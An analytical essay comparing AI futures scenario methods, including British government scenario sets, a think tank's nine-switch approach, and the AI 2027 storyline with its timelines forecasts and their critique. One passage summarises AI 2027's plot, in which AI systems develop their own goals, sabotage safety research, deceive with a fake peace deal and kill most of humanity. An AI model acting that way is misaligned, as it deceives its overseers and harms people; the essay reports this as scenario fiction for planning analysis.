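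In Transformation Economy, two American companies control nearly all of the market (access 1). Most businesses use AI (adoption 5), and competition leads many of them to accept the legal risks of letting it work on its own. Unemployment reaches the level of a recession, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones (displacement 4). Britain loses almost all the growth economists would expect from such capable systems, because people without wages spend less and the profits go abroad. Knowing only how capable AI will be in 2030 is not enough to predict which of these two economies to expect.

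The two scenarios with slow progress differ from each other almost as much. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, a fall in AI share prices reduces growth for a while, and AI mainly affects junior jobs and jobs made up of set tasks. AI systems are equally capable in Open Frontier, but the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have nearly caught up with closed models. This makes AI cheap and reduces dependence on the United States, but it also lets criminals and hostile states automate cyberattacks that last for weeks.

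### Two axes, nine switches or a computer search

The British method is one of several. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the usual workshop practice as taking the two most uncertain factors and combining their extremes into four themes. The World Economic Forum's four futures for jobs follow this pattern, using the speed of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce as the two factors. Four scenarios are easy to remember and need little checking, but only two factors distinguish them. For example, the Forum's set has no separate scenario for a country that trains its workers well and then loses access to foreign AI systems.

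The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that writes for policymakers, started with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and tried to keep only those that were independent of one another. It dropped factors that act mainly through others, such as public backlash or a global economic crisis, and factors that mainly follow from others, such as job losses. Nine remained, each a statement that is either true or false. "Clear front-runner", for instance, is true if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors.

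Nine such switches allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team removed pairs and triplets that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions, and grouped what remained into about ten storylines. After expert feedback, it turned these into five scenarios with two endings each, which differ in the pace of progress and the concentration of power. The team estimates that computing power for the largest training runs at first grows 2.5-fold a year in the slowest scenario, the Plateau, and 3.5-fold in the fastest, Take-off.

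Because the Centre for Future Generations published reasons for some of its eliminations, outsiders can dispute them. For example, it ruled out scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement on AI. This assumes that the front-runner is American. An American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, but if the front-runner were Chinese, both conditions would be met.

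Another rule excluded any arms race between the United States and China in which AI has not yet automated much of AI research. The team reasoned that governments would not make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that such automation brings. The British team thought a future close to this was worth describing. In its Open Frontier scenario, AI systems do not fully automate AI research, but the world has split into American and Chinese spheres and cyberwarfare is driving escalation.

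Under a third rule, the Centre for Future Generations left out scenarios with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It says this combination is plausible, but that misuse matters more for policy and it had to limit the number of scenarios. (The published notation reverses the rule, listing the case with failed safeguards as the one removed.) A reader who does not know about this rule could easily conclude that powerful open-weight models always lead to large-scale misuse.

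Abdelwahed and colleagues use a program, Polyscene, to select the scenarios. An analyst specifies the actors, what each wants, which events are possible and what has to be true before each event. The analyst also names the drivers, the facts whose final values distinguish one future from another. The program searches all chains of events up to a chosen length and returns exactly one scenario for each combination of final driver values it can reach, even if several chains lead to it.

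The simplified version of Shell's exercise has two drivers, whether the oil cartel holds together and whether the region is at war, which together allow four outcomes. When a story can have at most three events, the program finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, an importing country resupplies its ally and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows.

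A larger case covers six countries, which form 15 pairs. Each pair is either at war or not, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible outcomes, but the program can reach only eight of them within five events. Five of those have one war and three have two. The analyst picks the event limit, and raising it to seven increases the number of reachable outcomes to eleven.

The eight scenarios start from the situation on 1 January 2021 and include all three wars that broke out among those countries in the next five years. Abdelwahed and colleagues wrote the rules after those wars had begun, which weakens this as evidence, and they offer the comparison as an illustration rather than a test in its own right. The program discards every story that ends the way the organisation already expects. Here the organisation expected no war, so the set contains no peaceful future.

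Their cases are about wars and shipping routes. To use the program on AI, someone would first have to write down what causes AI progress and what follows from it, which experts dispute. Another drawback is that the program compares only the endings. Two paths to the same state in 2030 would count as one scenario, even if governments had three years' warning in one and three weeks' warning in the other.

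A cruder way to measure the diversity of any two British scenarios, which needs no program, is to add up the differences between their scores on each axis. In the 2023 set, Unpredictable Advanced AI and Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge are 11 points apart out of a possible 20, the second-largest gap among the ten pairs. Yet the Government Office for Science merged them into Take-Off in 2026 because they overlapped in dealing with AI systems that do not do what people intend. Their scores differed widely on access, safety and use, but the scores could not show that the two stories had the same subject.

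### Whether the axes match what experts dispute

Sarma and colleagues sort the disagreements among experts into three cruxes: capability (whether larger versions of current systems will be enough), diffusion (how quickly the economy will absorb them) and takeoff (how fast capability will grow once AI does much of AI research). A set of scenarios meant to show the range of expert opinion should vary these three separately.

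The British set of 2026 puts capability and takeoff on the same axis. A score of 1 means that constraints slow progress, and a score of 5 means that automated research speeds it up dramatically. This suits people who expect steady progress or an early acceleration. It cannot represent the view that current methods will fail by 2028 and a new approach will then bring very rapid gains, because the score describes a level in 2030, not the path to it or beyond. The Government Office for Science does raise this possibility in its outlook to 2040 for Slow Burn, warning that a slowdown could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough.

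The scenarios cover diffusion better, with one axis for adoption and another for labour displacement. But every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. An expert who expects AI to become very capable but spread slowly through hospitals, courts and small firms will not find that future among the five. The 2023 set included one such scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for adoption. Officials merged it into Take-Off, which scores 4 for adoption. The Government Office for Science still describes high capability with low adoption as possible, but no scenario now shows it.

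The Centre for Future Generations has the opposite strengths. It treats takeoff separately, by making automated AI research one of its nine switches. But it dropped rapid uptake and job losses because it regards both as results of other factors, such as how capable the systems are. That takes a side on diffusion, because people who expect AI to spread slowly think habits, laws and organisations will slow its uptake however capable it becomes.

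The British axes cover access, security and cooperation, which have no counterpart among the three cruxes. Sarma and colleagues are concerned with when very capable AI will arrive and what it will change, whereas a government also has to plan for who will control it.

### Futures missing from the British sets

The Government Office for Science scores capability from 1 to 5, which are the bounds of what it considers plausible for 2030, not absolute limits. Even at 1, AI systems are substantially more capable than those of 2026 and work about as well as a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks, so the scale leaves out a plateau. The Office renamed "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, and because developers could find new uses for existing systems even without major advances. The OECD does include a plateau, but at a time horizon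 that the best systems had already passed when its paper came out.

The British judgement about the likely level is therefore reasonable, but it makes the five scenarios less useful for testing plans. Suppose a department expects AI to cut its costs by a fifth before 2030. The main danger to that plan is that AI stops improving, and none of the scenarios includes that possibility.

Both sets are also "policy-off", meaning that they describe the future as if the government that will use them takes no new action. This lets officials use the scenarios to test new policies. If a scenario already included a national retraining scheme, for example, officials could not use it to find out what such a scheme would change. The Government Office for Science admits that it is implausible that the British government would do nothing until 2030.

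The convention of leaving out the British government's response matters most in the darker scenarios. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests and AI has become the decisive political issue. A real government would respond, well or badly, long before unemployment reached the level in the scenario. Other governments do act in these scenarios; in Take-Off, the United States brings its leading companies into a partnership with the state and decides who may use the best systems. Readers who miss the convention will see Britain doing nothing while other countries act, and may take that for a forecast.

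Policy-off writing also explains why the 2023 set had no largely benign future. Most of the experts consulted thought governments would have to intervene to control the risks and secure the benefits, so a scenario without intervention was unlikely to turn out well. The officials added that scenarios for testing strategy should challenge their readers and sometimes make them uncomfortable. The choice was coherent, but it meant that a reader of all five scenarios would see little of how AI might benefit the country.

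In 2026 the Government Office for Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. To reach a good outcome, the writers had to relax slightly their rule that British ministers take no new decisions. In the scenario, allied countries, including Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, have agreed on safety standards, and AI has transformed public services, which the government largely runs. It is hard to see how either could happen without new decisions by ministers. The scenario is still useful, but part of its success depends on policy that departments might want to test.

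Finally, according to the glossary of the Government Office for Science, axes should be independent of each other, but its annex lists many ways in which they are not. More capable AI tends to bring tighter control of access, weaker security, less cooperation, more adoption and more job losses. The 15,625 combinations are therefore far from equally plausible. For example, suppose labour displacement could be at most one point above adoption, because systems that few firms use cannot replace many workers. This invented rule would rule out six of the 25 pairs of scores on those two axes, and with them 3,750 combinations.

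Some of the links in the annex could work in either direction. Conflict between states could speed up a race to build more capable systems, but fear of those systems could also bring states together. Secure AI could displace more workers because firms would trust it to work unsupervised, yet the Augmented Growth scenario has the highest security score and the second-lowest displacement. The writers treated the links as tendencies that a good story may override, which is sensible because fixed rules would leave little more than a single scale of scenarios, from slow progress with few effects to fast progress with many.

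Every pair of scenarios in the 2026 set differs on at least five of the six axes, which makes it hard to learn what any one uncertainty contributes. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability but differ on access, security, adoption, displacement and cooperation, so nobody can tell from the two stories how much of the unemployment comes from having only two suppliers. A department that needs to know would have to write a variant of one scenario with only the access score changed, then work out which other scores have to change too.

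## Writing one detailed storyline: AI 2027 and its models

Writers who develop one story in detail can tell it twice and change a single decision, which the British scenario sets do not allow. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) does this for the arrival of superhuman AI. Its story runs period by period from mid-2025 and splits into two endings at a vote on whether to slow down. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "research-backed" and published five supporting forecasts with it, so readers can compare what comes from the models with what the writers made up.

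### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the lead author and works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. In *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2026) interviewed his co-author Eli Lifland, who wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the whole thing and did it again.

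Kokotajlo told Sun (2025), in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, that when the team got to the strangest part of 2027, they stopped writing and ran war games, in which participants played the decision-makers. The team ran about 25 war games in all and took ideas from them, but did not turn any single game into the plot. More than 100 people commented on a draft at the end of December 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging.

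The team finished the darker "race" ending first, then wrote a "slowdown" ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland told Filan that they also worried a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. For a while they tried to write a version in which humanity takes much longer than two or three months to make AI safe, but they could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. In the slowdown ending they published, a short pause happens to be enough, so the two endings differ in luck as well as in the vote.

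In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that get better at coding, and by early 2026 they make its software research 50% faster. In early 2027, with coding almost fully automated, China steals the company's leading model and comes within months of catching up. OpenBrain's systems take over its research, and about a year after automating coding it has superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The systems have also developed their own goals, and staff see signs that they are sabotaging safety research. A departing employee leaks the warnings to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. If it votes to keep racing, the systems build successors that share their goals, spread through government and industry, make a fake peace deal with their Chinese counterparts, and in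 2030 kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. If it votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, and the later deal with China involves AI systems from both countries, of which only the American ones serve people.

### The five supporting forecasts

Lifland told Filan how much most of the forecasts shaped the story. Kokotajlo has given a similar account, which also covers the security forecast.

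| Forecast | Question | Influence on the story |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | How much computing power will the companies have? | The team did most of this early and put the numbers straight into the story. |
| AI goals | What will very capable systems want? | The team listed hypotheses and used the one it thought likeliest. |
| Security | Who could steal a leading model? | It supported the theft and informed some of the cyberattacks. |
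| Takeoff | How long after coding will superintelligence follow? | It helped to space the milestones. |
| Timelines | When will AI automate coding? | It mainly explained a date the team had already chosen. |

The training of a model called Agent-1 shows how AI 2027 turned a forecast into a scene. Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast, also helped with the parts of the story about compute. In the chapter for late 2025, Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, 200 times the 2 × 10²⁵ that the chapter gives for GPT-4. AI 2027 adds a company that is building the biggest data centres the world has ever seen, with competitors three to nine months behind. The number determines roughly how large the training run is, but not whether a single company will lead, whether Agent-1's successors will be good at AI research, or whether China will steal one of them.

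Of the forecasts, the one for compute fed most directly into the text, but the plot depended on it least. Lifland said that the team could adjust the compute numbers after writing a chapter without changing much else. But moving the date of the breakthrough by a year, or doubling the speed of what followed, would have meant rewriting a large part of the story.

For each milestone in the takeoff forecast, the team estimated how long human researchers would need to reach the next one without AI help, then divided by how much the AI systems would speed them up. In an example Lifland gave from memory, three years of human work with a fivefold speed-up would take about seven months. The team had survey answers for some of the speed-ups but relied on rough judgement for the human-only times.

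### How the timelines model works

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimate when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. It must also be cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer on 5% of its computing power. Their simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend. It takes these inputs, with 80% ranges in brackets:

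| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | the same |
| Chance that doubling times stay constant | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
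| Chance that each takes 10% more | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the system fast and cheap | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | the same |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | the same |
| Speed-up of algorithmic research once the superhuman coder exists | 8.5-fold (2.5 to 40) | 5.5-fold (2 to 20) |

Getting from a horizon of H₀ to one of H takes n = log₂(H / H₀) doublings. If the doubling time T stays constant, this takes n × T months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes

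T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

With Lifland's central values, the time horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which takes 16.3 doublings. That would take 73 months if the doubling time stays constant and 37 months if each doubling is faster than the last. Jurkovic's lower requirement takes 10 doublings, or 45 months at a constant pace and 29 months at an accelerating one. Both forecasters then add the time needed to make the system fast and cheap, and subtract the lead that companies' internal systems have over public ones.

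The last input shortens all of these times, because AI systems help with AI research before they can take it over. The program moves through the remaining work and speeds up algorithmic research as AI gets closer to the superhuman coder. It repeats the calculation many times with different values drawn from the ranges. Lifland's resulting median was August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

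Lifland puts more weight on a second method. It starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering, and adds the time needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. His central estimates include 18 months for AI to handle longer tasks, 3 for larger codebases and 6 for working without automatic feedback. The estimates for all seven gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Some have little evidence behind them. For the feedback gap, Lifland combined three rough guesses, asked the language model o3-mini for the resulting range and accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right. The professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated 18 months for the same gap rather than 6.

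| Median date for a superhuman coder, April 2025 | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After other considerations, such as geopolitics | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

In the story, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. All three final estimates are later, although 2027 was one of the most likely single years in both models.

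### The critique of the growth curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal reviewed the code and documentation in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection is to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which the OECD later also used for its accelerated class. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the doublings together take at most 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite within four years however low it starts. The table below applies the formula to Lifland's requirement of ten years, first from the real starting point of 15 minutes and then from 15 nanoseconds. It leaves out the effect of AI on AI research.

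| Each doubling is shorter by | Months needed from 15 minutes | Months needed from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 234 |
| 5% | 51 | 84 |
| 10% | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 22 | 22 |

If each doubling of the AI time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, making the first AI system 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by only eight months. Changing the percentage has a far larger effect, but the original model fixed it at exactly 10% in every run with shrinking doublings. When a Reddit user ran the full program with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half the runs do not use shrinking doublings.

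The AI Futures Project gave two main reasons to expect AI's time horizon to grow faster than exponentially. METR's recent doubling times were shorter than its older ones, and people seem to find the step from one-month to two-month tasks easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal replies that many curves fit a recent speed-up, and that long projects may be harder for AI because it has fewer examples to learn from. To show how weakly the data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with an arguable justification, gave forecasts for the superhuman coder that ranged from less than a year away to never.

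Some of the other problems were in how the model was presented to readers. The runs that Lifland and Jurkovic labelled "exponential" also grew faster than exponentially, because the program assumed in every run that AI was helping with research. They fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves instead. A graph on the *AI 2027* website, which the team also shared on social media as support for its prediction, did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the figure in the model was 10%.

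Lifland and Kokotajlo replied within days, thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, dropped one of their arguments for the bend and promised clearer documentation. But they defended their main conclusion, writing that even without the bend, the model would give more than a 10% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. They also defended using judgement where there were no data. They pointed out that an unconstrained curve for RE-Bench would level off at a score of about 0.5, although known solutions already reach 1.0.

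That defence works for RE-Bench, because a forecaster shouldn't accept a ceiling that people have already exceeded. It works less well for the bend, because there is no comparable evidence to show whether the right figure is 5%, 10% or zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a model has to match past data, and considers titotal too strict in several places. The two sides also wanted different things from the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo called it the best available, but the best available model can still be too weak to plan around. titotal advised people to make plans that would still work if they were very wrong about AI.

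Lifland had already revised the model in May, before the critique appeared, following suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. The revision moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to February 2029, and the second method's from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change was to include diminishing returns, meaning that each further advance in software takes more research than the last. This added 13 of the 18 months in the simpler method. titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

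In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added that they had found a programming error, which made the program overstate how much AI would speed up research on the way to the superhuman coder. In their example, the program used a speedup factor of 3.06 at the halfway point, where they had intended 1.87. The error shifted the median by about nine months. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

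### How far the research supports the story

The team chose the date in the title before it built the models. When the team began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027. He thought that AI systems already did well at most things except long tasks, and that more training on long tasks might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark that seemed likely to stay hard for AI systems beyond 2027. METR published its trend in March 2025, weeks before the story appeared. Lifland told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning and led to few changes in the story.

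The research still had some influence, because the team worked on the models and the story in parallel for months. Lifland's median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s to around 2031 as he worked on the forecast, while Kokotajlo's moved to a later year, 2028. They considered setting the story a year later, but decided the extra work would not change its lessons. Kokotajlo has said they would have rewritten it if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

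The model was therefore a check that the story could have failed. If METR's data had shown a doubling time of two years, even Jurkovic's ten doublings would have taken 20 years at a constant pace and 13 with the 10% reduction, which would have ruled out 2027. But the model could not single out 2027, since its ranges also allowed 2026 and 2035. The research supports the claim that AI could automate coding by 2027 much more strongly than it supports the particular month in the story.

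The team published no forecast of the politics in AI 2027. Sun asked Kokotajlo how the team had decided that Vice President Vance would win the 2028 election. They had asked people in Washington, who did not know either, and then picked their best guess. In an earlier draft, California passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and the team had to change this when the bill failed. A small committee's vote decides how the story ends, but the team published no forecast of how such a committee would vote.

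"Research-backed" fairly describes the project as a whole if it means that the writers did a lot of research and published it, but many readers will take it to mean that the events in the story came from that research. A label giving the source of each part would have prevented this. The compute figures come from a forecast, the AI systems' goals from a list of hypotheses, the date from the writers' judgement (checked against a model), and the election from a guess.

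### The AI Futures Model

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both the timelines and the takeoff forecasts with the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI system that could replace all of a company's human coders. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also had to do the work of 30 times as many engineers, each working 30 times as fast.

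The new model relates the time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by improvements in algorithms and data, instead of directly to calendar time. This matters because companies cannot keep increasing their spending and staff at current rates. If they have not automated much research within a few years, effective compute will grow more slowly, and so will the time horizon. The older, simpler method could represent this slowdown only by changing the doubling time.

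Lifland now gives a 90% probability that the curve will bend, meaning that each doubling of the horizon will need a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. That is twice the probability he gave in the original model, but he allows for a wide range of strengths, including bends too weak to matter. He argues mainly that AI should eventually beat the best human at tasks of any length, and that a horizon measured in human working time would then have no limit. To set the strength of the bend, he first wrote down how hard various steps seemed to him, such as going from a 100-year task to a 500-year one, and then looked at what his answers implied for the curve. He also gave some weight to past data.

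After coding, the model covers research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret them. The team expects faster coding alone to have a limited effect, because a company still has to run its experiments on a fixed number of chips. According to Lifland, even unlimited coding ability would speed up software research only about 15-fold. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it could keep progress accelerating for longer.

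In its simplest form, with a fixed supply of chips, this part of the model depends on two numbers, M and β. A tenfold gain in software efficiency makes research 10^M times as productive, because the AI systems have better taste. To get another tenfold gain, the company has to multiply its accumulated research by 10^β. Each tenfold gain therefore takes 10^(β − M) times as long as the one before. If β is 2 and M is 3, each gain takes a tenth as long as the last, and software improves explosively. If M is 1 instead, each gain takes ten times as long, and progress slows even though AI is doing the research.

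The team estimates M partly by asking people how much better the best researchers at AI companies are than typical ones, and partly by looking at how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other fields. They estimate β by running the model on the past, starting in the early or mid-2010s. The full version also includes growth in the supply of chips, which the old takeoff forecast left out.

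The changes give AI less influence on research before it can automate coding, which is one reason the team now puts less probability on 2027. They don't remove titotal's main objection. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045. Lifland answered that this was unavoidable until forecasters found a trend that more people were willing to extend in the same way. The new model is easier to argue about because a critic can now dispute M or β separately, but its dates still depend on the forecaster's judgement.

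### For and against so much detail

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in detail because they found most claims about the future too vague to check. Nobody can disprove the claim that AI will change everything, but if a story gives dates, readers can see years later who was right. Detail also makes disagreements more productive. Kokotajlo told Sun that if two people each write a scenario, even a page long, they can look for the first date on which the scenarios differ. They may find that they agree about the next three years and disagree only about what happens once AI can do research.

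He also argues, as does the Hudson Institute, that writing each step exposes gaps. In one of the war games, a player suggested using advanced AI to build a reliable lie detector, which the team had not thought of. The American and Chinese leaders could then test each other every day for treaty violations, which made possible a treaty that nobody would otherwise have trusted. The American president also used the detector to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. The slowdown ending exposed another gap, because a story in which the world takes years to make AI safe needs a reason for China to wait.

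The objection is that detail makes the writers seem to know more than they do. Each added event makes the story less likely, even if it makes the story easier to believe. If each of twenty steps has a 90% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all twenty happen is about 12%. Lifland recalled putting the probability that AI systems would develop the specific goals in the story at perhaps 10% or 20%, and Kokotajlo called the chance of the exact scenario "extremely small". The story presents those goals as plot events, written by a professional writer whose task was to make them engaging.

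Picking the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. A writer who always chose the more likely outcome would never include such an event, yet the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thought *AI 2027* probably had too few surprises, but he knew that critics would object to any specific one.

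Kokotajlo replied to Sun that people should write more scenarios, so that readers see a tree of possibilities. The AI Futures Project held a contest for alternatives and got about 15 entries, most of them low quality. Until others write better ones, readers have two branches by the same team, which share many assumptions. In both, for example, one American company leads. Lifland told Filan that a closer race would probably narrow the gap between what companies have and what the public sees, and could increase the pressure to race. Comparing the two endings shows readers what the team thinks depends on the vote, but not what depends on having a single leader.

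Detail is most useful for working out what a view of the future implies. It is less useful for testing that view later, because the writers can correctly say that any event that didn't happen was only one of many possibilities. Readers can still check individual claims, such as the size of a training run by a given date, but they can learn much less from whether the whole story comes true, since its writers never expected it to.

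## Attaching probabilities to scenarios, or declining to

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their exact story very unlikely. Both the British organisation and the OECD deliberately left likelihoods out of their scenario sets.

### Why two public bodies give no likelihoods

The Government Office for Science puts likelihoods "outside the scope" of its 2026 scenarios because of deep uncertainty, which it says neither more data nor calculation can resolve. Yet its own practice suggests that more data can help. Three years of evidence changed its view of the odds, and it renamed "AI Disappoints" because, by 2026, it thought a conclusive disappointment unlikely.

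A better reason for not assigning probabilities is that the five scenarios overlap. The Office expects the real future to include elements of each, and perhaps to move from one to another. Probabilities are only sure to add up to 100% if exactly one of the outcomes will happen. Suppose that in 2030 few firms rely on AI but criminals use it heavily. Someone would have to decide whether that world counts as Slow Burn or Open Frontier before anyone could assign probabilities to the two.

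Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the OECD's four classes because they consider AI's course too uncertain. In March 2025, the OECD's expert group had discussed a proposal to define mutually exclusive scenarios and assess how likely each was (OECD, 2025). Hobbs and colleagues later interviewed nine experts and asked them eight questions, including what performance they expected from AI systems by 2030, but did not ask for any probabilities.

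An attentive reader can still infer something about likelihood from both sets. When the OECD's experts described the AI they expected in 2030, their answers matched the middle two of its four classes, "progress slows" and "progress continues", although they thought a much wider range plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* introduces the same four classes as all plausible, and a reader who knows only that has no reason to favour the middle two. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, but in its Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete to develop it. The Office thus implies that this scenario is less likely than the others.

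### What goes wrong with numbers and without them

People who favour probabilities answer that readers will supply their own if the experts don't. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) looked at this problem in American planning for AI and other new weapons technology. They conclude that leaving out probabilities avoids some errors but introduces others.

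One argument against relying on probabilities is that people treat small ones as zero. Before 11 September 2001, American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely. Probabilities also cover only the outcomes somebody has thought of. The alternative is to ask what an event would do, however likely it is. In 2001, a smallpox exercise called Dark Winter revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash, lessons that held whether or not an attack was likely.

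People who decline to estimate probabilities still act as if they had estimated them. Montgomery and Nelson describe planners who settle on one scenario even when they have several, prefer the one that fits their existing beliefs, and give frightening outcomes too much weight. They cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher, who reported that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. Planning for surprise attacks encourages governments to keep weapons on hair-trigger alert, which makes accidental war more likely.

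Numerical estimates can be just as bad. Montgomery and Nelson recall that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and later called the estimate gibberish. These examples were picked because they are vivid, so they show that both kinds of error happen but not which is more common.

Montgomery and Nelson recommend using both approaches and keeping scenarios free of "heroic assumptions" about technology. Following that rule still requires judging probability. The assumptions they say to avoid include machine learning methods that do not exist yet. A writer who followed this advice in 2020 would have left out any future in which developers found a new way to train models to reason, which they did within a few years.

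### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have also argued about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say which were more likely. Its next assessment used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

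Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers cannot judge how serious a threat is without some idea of its probability, and that if experts don't estimate it, users will make their own, less informed guesses. A small calculation supports him by showing how much guesses can differ when they are all consistent with the IPCC's published range of warming. A reader who spreads the chances evenly over the range gets an 18% chance of more than 5 °C. A reader who thinks the middle is most likely, with the chances falling in a straight line towards both ends, gets less than 7%.

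Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied the same year in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but history happens only once. They added that population, income and technology depend on one another, so researchers can't build a scenario by drawing a value for each at random. They also feared that people would mistake expert guesses for knowledge.

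Their point about interdependence is a reason to estimate probabilities for whole scenarios instead of multiplying separate probabilities. The harder problem is that emissions depend on what governments choose to do. This problem is greater for the British AI scenarios, which assume that ministers take no new action. Any probability for Take-Off would have to be conditional on Britain taking no new action, which the Office itself considers implausible.

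Later events favour Schneider. Modellers designed RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway, to explore an unlikely, high-risk future. But as Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters described in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), a sizeable part of the research on climate impacts had used it as "business as usual", meaning what happens if nobody does anything more. The pathway leads to almost 5 °C of warming by 2100 and would require about a fivefold increase in coal use. Hausfather and Peters thought warming of about 3 °C was more likely under the policies of the time. They wanted researchers to keep using RCP8.5 but label it an unlikely worst case.

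AI scenarios could also carry a label like that, which needs no percentage. Without labels, scenario names influence readers' sense of what is likely. "Progress continues" sounds like the normal course of events and "progress accelerates" like a departure from it, although Hobbs and colleagues chose the names to describe growth rates, not likelihoods.

### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

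Percentages are easy to misuse on a detailed storyline because the chances of its steps multiply. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening in full. If each later step keeps its 80% chance even after an earlier one has failed, the chance that exactly one step fails is about 27%.

| Steps that turn out differently | Chance |
|---|---|
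| None | 11% |
| One | 27% |
| Two | 30% |
| Three | 20% |
| Four or more | 12% |

In practice, a failed step often changes everything after it, so these figures overstate how accurate the story is likely to be. Even on these figures, the writer should expect to get about two steps wrong. With two possible outcomes at each step, there are 1,024 possible stories. The original is by far the most likely, because any particular story with one change has less than a 3% chance. A storyline can therefore be its writer's best guess and still be very unlikely. Readers easily miss this because people tend to judge a detailed story more probable than a vague one (the conjunction fallacy).

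A class of scenarios such as "progress continues" covers a huge number of stories, so it can have a probability of 30% or 40%. Comparing that with the 11% for one story would be a mistake. If someone published four storylines with their probabilities, most of the total would probably belong to stories nobody had written.

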